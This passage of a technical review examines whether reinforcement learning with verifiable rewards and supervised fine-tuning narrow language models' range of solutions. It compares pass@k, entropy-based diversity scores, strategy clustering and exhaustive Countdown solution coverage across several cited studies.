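Mingjie Liu and colleagues made the opposing case in May 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that RLVR can extend what a model can solve if training runs long enough and covers varied tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu's team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and added several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically reset. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that the ProRL evidence comes from tasks on which the base model performs poorly, particularly puzzles from Reasoning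 Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

Four of the eight people who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* also worked on ProRL, and the paper's tests support part of the ProRL claim. In one Reasoning Gym task, a model must colour a graph with 20 vertices so that no two connected vertices share a colour. ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 88% of these puzzles at the first attempt and all of them within eight, while the base model solved none at the first attempt and 90% within 4,096. On another task, boxnet, the trained model still led the base model by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

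On other Reasoning Gym tasks, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained model when both were given more attempts. On a harder set of graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model scored 96% with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On questions about family relationships, the trained model scored 84% with one attempt and the base model 14%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 100% and the trained model 88%.

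Some of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. The totals of 48 gained and 175 lost come from standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, language and factual knowledge, and include no Reasoning Gym puzzles. ProRL trained on Reasoning Gym data, and its strongest gains appear there. Liu and colleagues ask whether long RLVR can make some problems newly solvable, while Wu and colleagues ask whether it makes more problems solvable than it loses, so the answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is no.

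Answer format accounts for another part. Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave Reasoning Gym answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters, while the trained model generally used the expected form. Under a strict checker, a model that has only learned the right format can appear to have learned to solve the puzzle. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the checker more flexible, so their scores are not directly comparable with ProRL's original scores.

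Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tested both ProRL models on 115 competition-style problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. They checked the reference answers with stronger models. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, version 1 solved 7.8% of the problems and version 2 solved 9.6%. Skywork-OR1-7B solved 21.2% of the 99 problems that its own base model had failed.

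These are gains, but the test cannot show losses, because the base model's score starts at zero. It also slightly favours the trained model. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 1,024 attempts has a 37% chance of entering the set because the model fails all 1,024, and the base model might well solve it on a second run. As in the comparison with DAPO, imitation produced larger gains. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which learned from a stronger model's traces, solved 58.9% and 66.4% of the problems that their base models had failed, though their training differed in other ways too.

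More training has not clearly shifted the balance between gains and losses. Version 2 of ProRL had more training than version 1, and gains rose from 36 to 48 while losses rose from 163 to 175, so the net loss stayed at 127. Wu and colleagues also tracked a DAPO run from the same base model. On OlympiadBench, gains fell from 13 problems at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61.

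Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a drop in pass@256 can hide real learning. They followed problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable early in RLVR, while the model stopped solving a larger number of problems it had previously solved. They attribute the losses largely to continued updates on problems that the model can already solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to new abilities is the lack of a learning signal on problems the model never solves, and proposes training on a curriculum. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports an exception on one family of synthetic programming puzzles. With staged training, a 4-billion-parameter model went from no complete solutions in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving the whole family.

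### Losses during supervised fine-tuning

Coverage can start to fall before RLVR begins. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes through 30,000 reworded mathematics problems. Accuracy at one attempt kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. When they continued training the smaller model with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, pass@k could still fall at larger k. In the workshop version, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), they say that pass@k fails to recover.

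For each GSM8K problem, they also sampled 100 traces from Gemma-2-2B and counted the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. Both this count and the variety of final answers fell as SFT continued. The sequence count is closer to a count of solution paths than pass@k is, although it treats two traces that do the same sums in a different order as different.

Dang and colleagues explain the decline with an inequality. If e is the model's average error rate across problems and v is the variance of its success rates, then

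average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2)

Training that makes a model certain of its answers, right or wrong, pushes its success rate on each problem towards 0 or 1. This raises v and lowers the ceiling on pass@k, even if e improves a little. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and one that solves every problem half the time both have e = 0.5, but v is 0.25 for the first and zero for the second. At k = 8 the ceilings are about 94% and 99.6%. The first model's actual pass@8 is only 50%, so the inequality gives the direction of the effect but can badly understate its size.

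These results do not necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that SFT preserved or widened coverage, because the baselines differ. Wu and colleagues compared a finished SFT model with the model before SFT, while Dang and colleagues compared later stages of SFT with earlier ones. Imitation could first teach a model new approaches and then, with repetition, make it settle on a few. The data and model size also matter. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 varied examples with traces from DeepSeek-R1, pass@k on AIME 2024 eventually rose more slowly but did not fall.

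Two other studies place losses at this stage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) links the shrinkage during SFT to decision points in the training data, where a solution could go more than one way. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* finds that Olmo 3's thinking models lose the most variety in meaning at SFT. Many of the base models in Wu and colleagues' counts had already been through SFT of this kind, so the counts leave out any coverage they lost then.

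### What pass@k leaves out

Whether a problem counts as lost or gained depends on how many attempts each model gets. Even 8,192 failures in a row establish, with 95% confidence, only that the model's success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. On the puzzles with 20 vertices, the base model solved 25% within 128 attempts, while the trained model solved 100%. Within 4,096 attempts, the base model solved 90% and the trained model 100%, so most of what looked like new ability at 128 attempts was a large gain in reliability.

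RLVR often makes a model's sampling less random, so comparing it with the base model at the same temperature may put it at a disadvantage at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explained only part of the gap.

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at the largest sample counts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Real models don't guess uniformly, but the base model probably benefits more from luck than the trained model because its wrong answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues found that final answers became more concentrated after RLVR, even in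 some models whose token entropy rose. They also mention a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and note that RLVR looks better by that measure.

The decline also appears in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests, so guessing cannot explain all of it. On one version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 10 problems and lost 21.

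Checkers can also reject correct answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues document seven ways common checkers do this, such as marking three correct numbers wrong because they are in a different order. These errors are likely to lower the base model's scores more than the trained model's, since RLVR rewards whatever format the checker accepts. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a response's answer boxes, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. However, that rule also gives a response with several boxed answers more than one chance to be right.

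Even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, a steady pass@k could hide the loss of a method. Suppose a base model solves the pens and notebooks problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by swaps in another 30%. Its pass@8 is over 99.9%. If training leaves it using algebra every time, with a success rate of 95%, its pass@8 is still over 99.9%. The problem counts as preserved, although the model no longer uses swaps. A problem can also count as lost when the model still picks a good method but has started to make mistakes in carrying it out. The 14-billion-parameter models could therefore have reached 99.1% retention whether they kept all their methods or only one for each problem.

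## Scoring diversity automatically, and where the scores disagree

Pass@k can miss the loss of a method, so researchers also score how much the sampled responses differ from one another. Several such scores are in common use, but they measure different things and can move in opposite directions on the same models.

### What each score counts

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in a response. Final-answer entropy measures how evenly the responses spread over the different answers, regardless of the working.

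Self-BLEU, a common word-overlap score, measures how many of each response's short word sequences also appear in the other responses, then averages the results, so a high score means that the responses repeat one another. Embedding scores, like the one Tian and colleagues used for vision-language models, measure the average distance between responses' embeddings. Clustering groups responses with similar embeddings and counts each group as one method. A researcher can also ask a language model how many methods a set of responses contains.

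The pens and notebooks problem shows how some of these scores can mislead. One solution opens with "Suppose that n of the items are notebooks" and sets up an equation. A second opening, "Call the notebook count x", leads to the same equation in different words. A third, "Suppose that all of the items are pens", leads to the other method, swapping pens for notebooks. The table compares three imaginary models. The first always uses the first opening, and the other two use it half the time. After the opening, each model completes the solution the same way every time and gets the right answer. "Words in common" is the number of different words that appear in both openings divided by the number that appear in either.

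| Openings the model uses | Words in common | Token entropy, summed over the response | Final-answer entropy | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose that n of the items are notebooks" only | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| The same, or "Call the notebook count x" | 8% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| The same, or "Suppose that all of the items are pens" | 60% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 |

Rephrasing the single method cuts the overlap from 100% to 8%. The second model is the most varied of the three by this score, although it uses only one method. Token entropy rises by the same amount for a new phrasing as for a new method, and final-answer entropy stays at zero throughout.

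Embeddings depend less on exact wording, but every solution to this problem is about pens and notebooks, so a difference in method may change the distance between embeddings only a little. A language model can ignore wording if prompted to, but its count depends on how finely it divides methods. An equation for the number of notebooks and an equation for the number of pens could count as one method or two. The prompt can also fix the count in advance, as when Chen, Li and Zou asked for exactly five patterns.

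### Token entropy and final-answer entropy

Wu and colleagues computed both entropies for five models before and after RLVR, using 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks. The entropies are in nats (natural logarithms), so an even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69.

| Model after RLVR | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Final-answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
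| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Final-answer entropy fell in all five models, while token entropy rose in two and fell in three. The 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork and AceReason, also rank differently on the two scores. Both started from the same base model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy and higher final-answer entropy than AceReason.

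Neither score is a good measure of how varied a model's methods are. Final-answer entropy includes wrong answers, so it tends to fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 16 of 32 responses are right and the other 16 all give different wrong answers, for an entropy of 2.08. If training raises the number of right answers to 28 and the other four still all differ, the entropy drops to 0.55. The drop would be the same even if the correct responses used twice as many methods as before.

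A model could gain or lose a whole method without visibly changing its token entropy, because the score is averaged over all the tokens in a response. ProRL-1.5B's responses average 6,479 tokens, so one choice per response between two equally likely methods would add only about 0.0001 to the average entropy. The observed rise of 0.08 is roughly 750 times as large, so it must come from uncertainty spread over many tokens.

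### Effective entropy and a count of strategies

Ordinary entropy also rises when a model finds more ways to be wrong. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, give an example from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of GRPO that reduces the influence of improbable tokens. Late in training, its token entropy rose sharply while its accuracy levelled off or declined. They propose a measure called effective entropy, which leaves out wrong responses:

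H_eff = −Σ r(o) π(o) log π(o)

The sum runs over all possible responses o. The model produces each one with probability π(o), and r(o) is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

This measure still combines accuracy with variety. If Z is the probability of a correct response, the formula becomes

H_eff = Z × (entropy among correct responses) − Z log Z

Two models can have nearly the same effective entropy even if they differ widely in accuracy and in how many correct responses they produce. A model that is right 20% of the time, with its successes spread evenly over eight responses, has an effective entropy of 0.74 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time, with its successes split evenly between two responses, has an effective entropy of 0.73 nats. The measure also treats every wording as a separate response, so paraphrases of one method would raise it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge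 that the diversity of strategies needs a separate test, and they ran one.

Fu and colleagues compared GRPO with VEPO, their own method, which adds effective entropy to GRPO's training objective. The added term raises the probability of correct responses, more strongly for less probable ones. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each method, sampled 32 responses to each MATH-500 problem, and kept the 441 of 500 problems for which both models had at least eight correct responses. For each problem, they drew eight correct responses per model at random, counted the strategies, and averaged over 10,000 draws. Because every draw contains eight correct responses, greater accuracy alone cannot raise the count.

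To count strategies, Fu and colleagues removed the final answers and converted the remaining reasoning into embeddings. They then clustered the embeddings, starting with each response in its own group and repeatedly merging the closest groups until the distance between them passed a threshold. They chose the threshold before comparing the two models, using pairs of responses that people had judged to share a strategy or not. Two responses shared a strategy if they followed the same mathematical plan, even if the wording differed.

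Two annotators judged 600 pairs and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a separate set of pairs, the clustering reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If these figures refer to pairs that share a strategy, about 12% of the pairs it grouped together used different strategies, and it separated 16% of the pairs that used the same one.

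The VEPO model used 2.68 strategies per problem and the GRPO model 2.31, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The difference was 0.31 with another embedding model, and 0.34 when Fu and colleagues compared only responses of similar length. The most common strategy accounted for 61% of the VEPO model's responses and 68% of the GRPO model's. The VEPO model also had higher average accuracy over six benchmarks, at 61.1% against 58.9%.

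This measures solution paths much more directly than entropy or pass@k does. Even the GRPO model averaged more than two strategies in eight correct responses, which is fairly far from mode collapse, though clustering errors may have inflated the number. But the comparison leaves out the base model, so we can't use it to measure how much GRPO narrowed the model's strategies. The confidence interval reflects variation among problems, not among training runs.

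The clustering errors could also favour VEPO. Its added term has its largest effect on improbable responses, and a response can be improbable because its phrasing is unusual. If the VEPO model phrases the same plan in more ways, the clustering may split that plan into several groups more often. Separate precision and recall figures for the two models would show whether this happened.

### Reasoning that hardly depends on the problem

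The scores so far compare responses to the same problem, so they can't detect a model that reasons about every problem in much the same way. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied this failure in agents, which are models that act over several turns, in tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In what they call template collapse, an agent's reasoning varies from sample to sample but depends little on the input. They separate the two kinds of variation with a standard identity:

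H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total entropy of the reasoning over all inputs, and H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains once the input is known. The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

Suppose two Sokoban puzzles are equally common, and one requires pushing a box left and the other right. The first agent has two ways of explaining each push and uses them equally often. Its reasoning has 1 bit of entropy within each puzzle and 2 bits overall, so the mutual information between reasoning and puzzle is 1 bit, enough to identify the puzzle. The second agent has four stock remarks, such as "I should plan before moving", and uses them equally often on both puzzles. Its reasoning has 2 bits of entropy within each puzzle, so by that measure it looks twice as varied as the first agent's,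 but it also has 2 bits overall, so the mutual information is zero.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly over all possible texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from a batch of inputs. They use the model to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every input in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces that are most probable after the input that produced them. In the example, it would be 100% for the first agent and 50%, the chance level, for the second. With 64 inputs, chance is about 1.6%.

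When Qwen2.5-3B was trained without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell early while entropy stayed high, and task success declined only later. Low variation in reward may explain this. It leaves little learning signal, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still update the model in ways that do not depend on the problem.

Wang, Gui and colleagues therefore tried training only on the inputs whose rewards varied most. With the PPO algorithm, this raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. In another Sokoban experiment, training on the quarter of inputs with the most varied rewards gave a retrieval accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the quarter with the least varied.

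The measure is only a rough guide to how well an agent performs. Across training runs with different settings, the rank correlation between mutual information and task success reached 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful agent solved 45% of puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, while the agent in another run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but never solved more than 16%.

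A model can also have high mutual information without having many methods. If an agent copies out each puzzle's layout and then applies one fixed procedure, its reasoning would be easy to match to its inputs. Template collapse is therefore a separate kind of narrowing, in which reasoning becomes more alike across different problems rather than across attempts at the same problem. It resembles the heavy use of one default pattern, but the measure compares whole texts and cannot isolate the pattern.

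### Which training stage loses the most

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras scored the output diversity of successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summarising and creative writing. The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Here, "base model" means the model before any SFT.

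| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | Preference training | RLVR | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or preference training) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By this score, SFT caused most of the loss in the Think version, and RLVR slightly reversed it. The Instruct version's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so its figure of −38 is a partial recovery from −62. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data, because the Think model was trained to imitate traces from two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Their study did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is tentative.

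Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the RLVR stage of the Instruct version removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. They were right 50% to 61% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed their performance there very little, which may explain why they stayed varied.

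The study also has a real case like the paraphrase example. On creative writing prompts, the Think model scored higher than the base model for varied word sequences (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for embedding diversity (0.20 versus 0.54). With only the word-level score, the study would have reported a large gain in diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning traces before computing any of these scores, so the scores compare only the text that followed. On a mathematics problem, a base model usually writes its working in the response, whereas a thinking model may do its working in the trace and then only summarise it in the response. Two summaries can look alike even if the traces contain different methods.

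As a partial check, the researchers made the Think models answer without a reasoning trace. Embedding diversity on the mathematics tasks hardly changed, which suggests that the missing traces don't explain the low scores there. They conclude that removing the trace doesn't restore diversity on any task, but their figures for news summaries contradict this. The final Think model's score rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so some of the recovered variety may come from worse writing.

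Karouzos and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only correct responses, to see how much of the drop in diversity came from losing varied correct answers rather than mistakes. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the drop remained, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Much of the apparent narrowing on these tasks therefore comes from models making fewer and less varied errors.

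### What a sound count needs

A count of methods should use only correct responses, and the same number from each model. Suppose two models both use one method in 90% of their correct responses and another in 10%. The chance of seeing both methods is 57% in eight correct responses but 81% in 16. The more accurate model would appear to have more methods only because it had more correct responses to count. On GSM8K, Olmo 3's base model had about 8.5 correct responses out of 16 and the Think model about 15. This difference would bias a count of groups but not the average distance between pairs.

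To compare equal numbers of correct responses, Fu and colleagues required eight from each model. This excluded 59 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, probably including many of the hardest, where a second method may matter most. Drawing more samples on hard problems would bring some of them back.

People should also check the clusters, using responses from every model in the comparison. Even when the overall error rate seems acceptable, clustering errors can create a false difference in measured diversity between two models if one varies its wording more. The same applies when a language model does the counting.

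A study also needs to state whether it measures variety in tokens, final answers, solution paths or reasoning patterns. The strategies that Fu and colleagues count are solution paths. A model could average 2.31 of them per problem and still use the same reasoning patterns, reflection and verification, in every response. Detecting that kind of narrowing would require a separate count of reasoning patterns.

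## A task whose solutions can all be listed

The scores above count only the solutions that a model produces, so they can't show how many it misses. For most mathematics problems, nobody knows how many valid solutions exist. Countdown, the number puzzle that Chen, Li and Zou used in an easier form, is an exception because a program can list every solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown to measure how many solutions two models lost during RLVR and where in a response they lost them.

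### Solution coverage

In this version, the model gets three or four numbers and must use each exactly once to reach the target. It can multiply and divide as well as add and subtract. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions include:

- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 5 − 7
- (9 − 5) × 7 − 4

The solver ignores differences in the order or grouping of sums and products, so 7 × 4 + 5 − 9 doesn't count as a new solution. A second solver, which shared no code with the first, produced the same lists for all 500 problems in a test.

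Solution coverage is the share of the listed solutions that appear in a fixed number of attempts:

coverage = (different valid solutions found) / (all valid solutions)

If a problem has five solutions and the model finds two of them in 320 attempts, coverage is 40%, however often the model repeats those two. Zhou and Li average coverage over all problems. A problem the model never solves has zero coverage, so the average depends on ability as well as variety.

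Different Countdown solutions are different solution paths, so coverage measures the variety of paths and not of reasoning patterns.

### Coverage during training

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO for 276 steps and tested it on 150 new problems. They also tested a public series of models that a developer had trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. According to philschmid's tutorial *Mini-R1*, that project aimed to reproduce the self-checking seen in DeepSeek's R1. For this second test, Zhou and Li removed 15 problems that might have been in the training data, leaving 135. The table gives percentages, with coverage measured over 320 attempts per problem.

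| Run and training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9 | 48.2 | 28.3 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 26.8 |

Coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, and by 43% in the GRPO run. But the PPO model ended with slightly higher coverage than its base model, so the 67% drop is from a peak that training had produced. The base model's score is low mainly because fewer than 3% of its responses had a valid format, so we don't know how many solutions it could have found if it had formatted its responses correctly. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also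 reports near-zero accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown.

The GRPO comparison has no base model. On a separate set of 300 problems, that run's coverage over 64 attempts rose from 35.8% at step 25 to 38.5% at step 100, then fell to 25.8% by step 450. In both runs, coverage rose and then fell, and most of the fall came while accuracy was still rising. On mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that most of the loss in coverage came after most of the gain in accuracy.

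Zhou and Li write that the PPO model's pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but their figures show a rise of about 5.6 times. A fiftyfold rise would fit a start at step 25. Accuracy peaked around step 150, and coverage then fell another 4 points.

The PPO model solved 91 of the 150 problems at step 50. At step 275 it still solved 58 of these and no others. Average coverage on those 58 problems fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, which is clear evidence of narrowing on problems that the model could still solve. These 58 problems account for a little under half of the total fall in coverage. The rest came from the 33 problems that the model no longer solved in up to 2,048 attempts each.

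Those 33 losses are harder to interpret. At step 275, only 29% of the model's responses contained an answer that the checker could read, and on the 33 lost problems none did. Zhou and Li allowed 1,024 tokens per response in training but only 256 in testing, so the model may still have been searching when it reached the limit. They re-scored the responses with a 256-token limit and found almost no change, but they had generated those responses under the same limit, so this check couldn't show whether it had cut answers off. The GRPO test allowed 1,024 tokens, and 94% of the final model's responses had a valid format, so a short limit can't explain the narrowing in that run.

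### Entering a path and completing it

A model can lose a solution because it no longer starts that way or because it starts but makes a mistake. To separate these, Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and operation. The first two solutions above belong to the "4 ×" family, and the third starts with "9 −". The 150 problems have 379 families, or about 2.5 each. The probability of solving a problem through a given family is then a product:

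P(solve through the family) = P(enter the family) × P(complete a solution, having entered)

Suppose a model starts with "4 ×" in 30% of its attempts and reaches a correct solution in half of those, so 15% of all its attempts succeed with a solution from that family. If training makes the model start with "4 ×" in only 1% of attempts but succeed in 80% of those, the share drops from 15% to 0.8%. The model now rarely uses the family, although it has become better at completing solutions in it.

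The families depend partly on how an expression is written, since (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 could also start with the 7. This matters little for the overall result, because the share of groups that the PPO model reached fell by 53% to 68% under each of the six ways Zhou and Li grouped the solutions.

They first tested where in a solution the model's probabilities had changed. They took 1,530 valid solutions written by the solver and calculated each token's probability under the PPO model at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token before the first operator, which divides a token's probability by about 90. In the rest of the solution it fell by 0.28 nats per token, which divides the probability by about 1.3. The fall in log-probability was therefore 16 times as large before the first operator as after it. In the GRPO run the falls were 8.08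 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11.

These ratios are per token, and the opening is much shorter than the rest. Over whole solutions in the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, a ratio of less than three. Most of the change is therefore at the start, but by a much smaller margin than "16 times" suggests. The largest fall was three tokens before the operator, at what Zhou and Li take to be the number that selects the family. But the two tokens closer to the operator changed far less, so the large fall could partly reflect a change in how the model lays out the start of an expression.

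In the second test, Zhou and Li chose up to two families per problem, starting with those that contained the most solutions, and began the model's response with words such as "Let me try: 4 ×". The PPO model at step 275 produced a valid solution from the chosen family 1.8% of the time without this opening and 21.2% of the time with it. Supplying the whole first calculation, such as 4 × 7 = 28, raised the rate to 27.6%.

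Part of this twelvefold rise follows from the design, because only the first figure depends on how often the model picks the chosen family. The test prompt also made the task harder, since without an opening the model solved 6.0% of these attempts by any route, compared with 28.5% in the ordinary test. Chance is a better baseline. Once the first number and operation are fixed, 7.0% of the possible ways to continue reach the target, so the model did about three times as well as random arithmetic. On 82 four-number problems, it completed 4.9%, against 1.3% by chance. Much of the 21.2% must therefore come from the three-number problems, which need little more work after the opening.

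In the GRPO run, giving the model an opening raised the rate at which it completed a solution in the chosen family from 10.4% to 18.8%, but lowered its rate of valid solutions of any kind from 43.4% to 35.4%. The model could use unfamiliar openings, but it found valid solutions more often when it chose its own.

Zhou and Li also inserted openings into failed responses to the 33 problems that the PPO model had stopped solving. The model then completed a solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time. But when it retried with no arithmetic supplied, it still found some valid solution 11.7% of the time, although up to 2,048 ordinary attempts at these problems had failed. This is another sign that the ordinary test understated what the model could do, perhaps because of its token limit.

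Their third test compared the same openings at steps 50 and 275. The completion rate rose by 10.7 percentage points, while the model's own choice of openings became more concentrated. The model had entered 28 families in at least 5% of its attempts at step 50 but in none of 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the openings for these families, the model completed 47.5% of its attempts at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model had lost the ability to use these paths. A few hundred ordinary samples can therefore miss a path that the model still uses well when given the opening.

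Those 28 families had all been fairly common before. On another 800 problems, Zhou and Li tested 276 families that the model never entered, whether or not it had used them earlier. The average completion rate was only 8.7%. So the model can still use some unseen paths, but there are many others it can rarely complete.

Zhou and Li attribute 65.5% of the rise in the PPO model's success rate between steps 50 and 275 to better completion and 34.5% to changes in which families it entered. Chen, Li and Zou, by contrast, found that success rates within a pattern often stayed about the same. The starting point may explain the difference. At step 50, the PPO model was still learning to give readable answers, and an unreadable answer counts as a failure to complete.

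Zhou and Li attribute the concentration to a feedback loop in which openings the model rarely tries receive little reinforcement and become rarer still.

### Attempts to recover the lost solutions

If the loss is mainly at the opening, changing how the model starts should recover more solutions than changing the prompt or the final answer. Zhou and Li compared seven changes to the step-275 PPO model, using 64 attempts at each of 100 problems. The scores are percentages.

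| Change | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6 | 10.4 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions, final answer only | 26.9 | 10.5 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions, reasoning only | 27.7 | 12.4 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Average the weights of layers 20–28 with those from step 50 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
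| Take half of the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Averaging the layers gave the best result for a single model, raising coverage by 4.1 percentage points (37% in relative terms) with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Taking half of the attempts from the earlier model raised coverage more, but pass@1 fell sharply because the earlier model is much less accurate.

The other results don't fit the explanation as well. Mixing in the earlier model's predictions during the reasoning raised coverage by 1.3 points, about the same as asking for another method (1.4) or raising the temperature (1.6). In a wider search over sampling settings, a temperature of 2.0 combined with a filter on very improbable tokens raised coverage from 10.8% to 19.4%, while pass@1 fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. That test used all 150 problems and 320 attempts at each, so its figures aren't directly comparable with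 those in the table, but they do show that sampling settings can recover a good deal of variety with some loss of accuracy.

Zhou and Li also divided the attempts evenly among all the openings that could lead to a solution. At step 275 this raised coverage by 7.7 points over ordinary sampling with the same token budget, but at step 50 it made no difference. This supports the idea that the later model had trouble choosing openings. The method is seriously limited in practice because the solver must already know which openings work.

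### Imitating several solutions per problem

To test whether a model must narrow as it learns Countdown, Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model the GRPO run started from, on solutions generated by the solver. They varied the number of solutions the model saw per problem. Every model in the table made 320 attempts at each of the same 135 test problems.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | Coverage (%) |
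|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 46.7 |
| SFT, one solution per problem | 12.0 | 47.1 |
| SFT, two solutions | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| SFT, four solutions | 33.3 | 70.9 |
| SFT, eight solutions | 29.3 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 26.8 |

Zhou and Li emphasise that SFT on four solutions gave more than 2.6 times the coverage of the final GRPO model. But the GRPO model was also almost ten points more accurate, and no SFT model matched its accuracy. The only SFT and GRPO models in the table with similar accuracy are SFT on a single solution and GRPO at step 25, and their coverage is nearly identical.

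A rougher comparison does favour SFT. On the separate set of 300 problems, the GRPO model at step 100 had a pass@1 of 32.1% and a coverage of 38.5%. SFT on four solutions reached 70.9% coverage at similar accuracy, though on different problems and with five times as many attempts. The gap is probably too large for those differences to explain. But the SFT models were trained on alternative solutions listed by a solver, whereas the GRPO model had to find its own.

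When Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 steps, the entropy of its responses fell to an average of 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. They conclude that the model had narrowed again. This is plausible, but they don't report the model's coverage after this training.

### Mathematics benchmarks and Olmo 3

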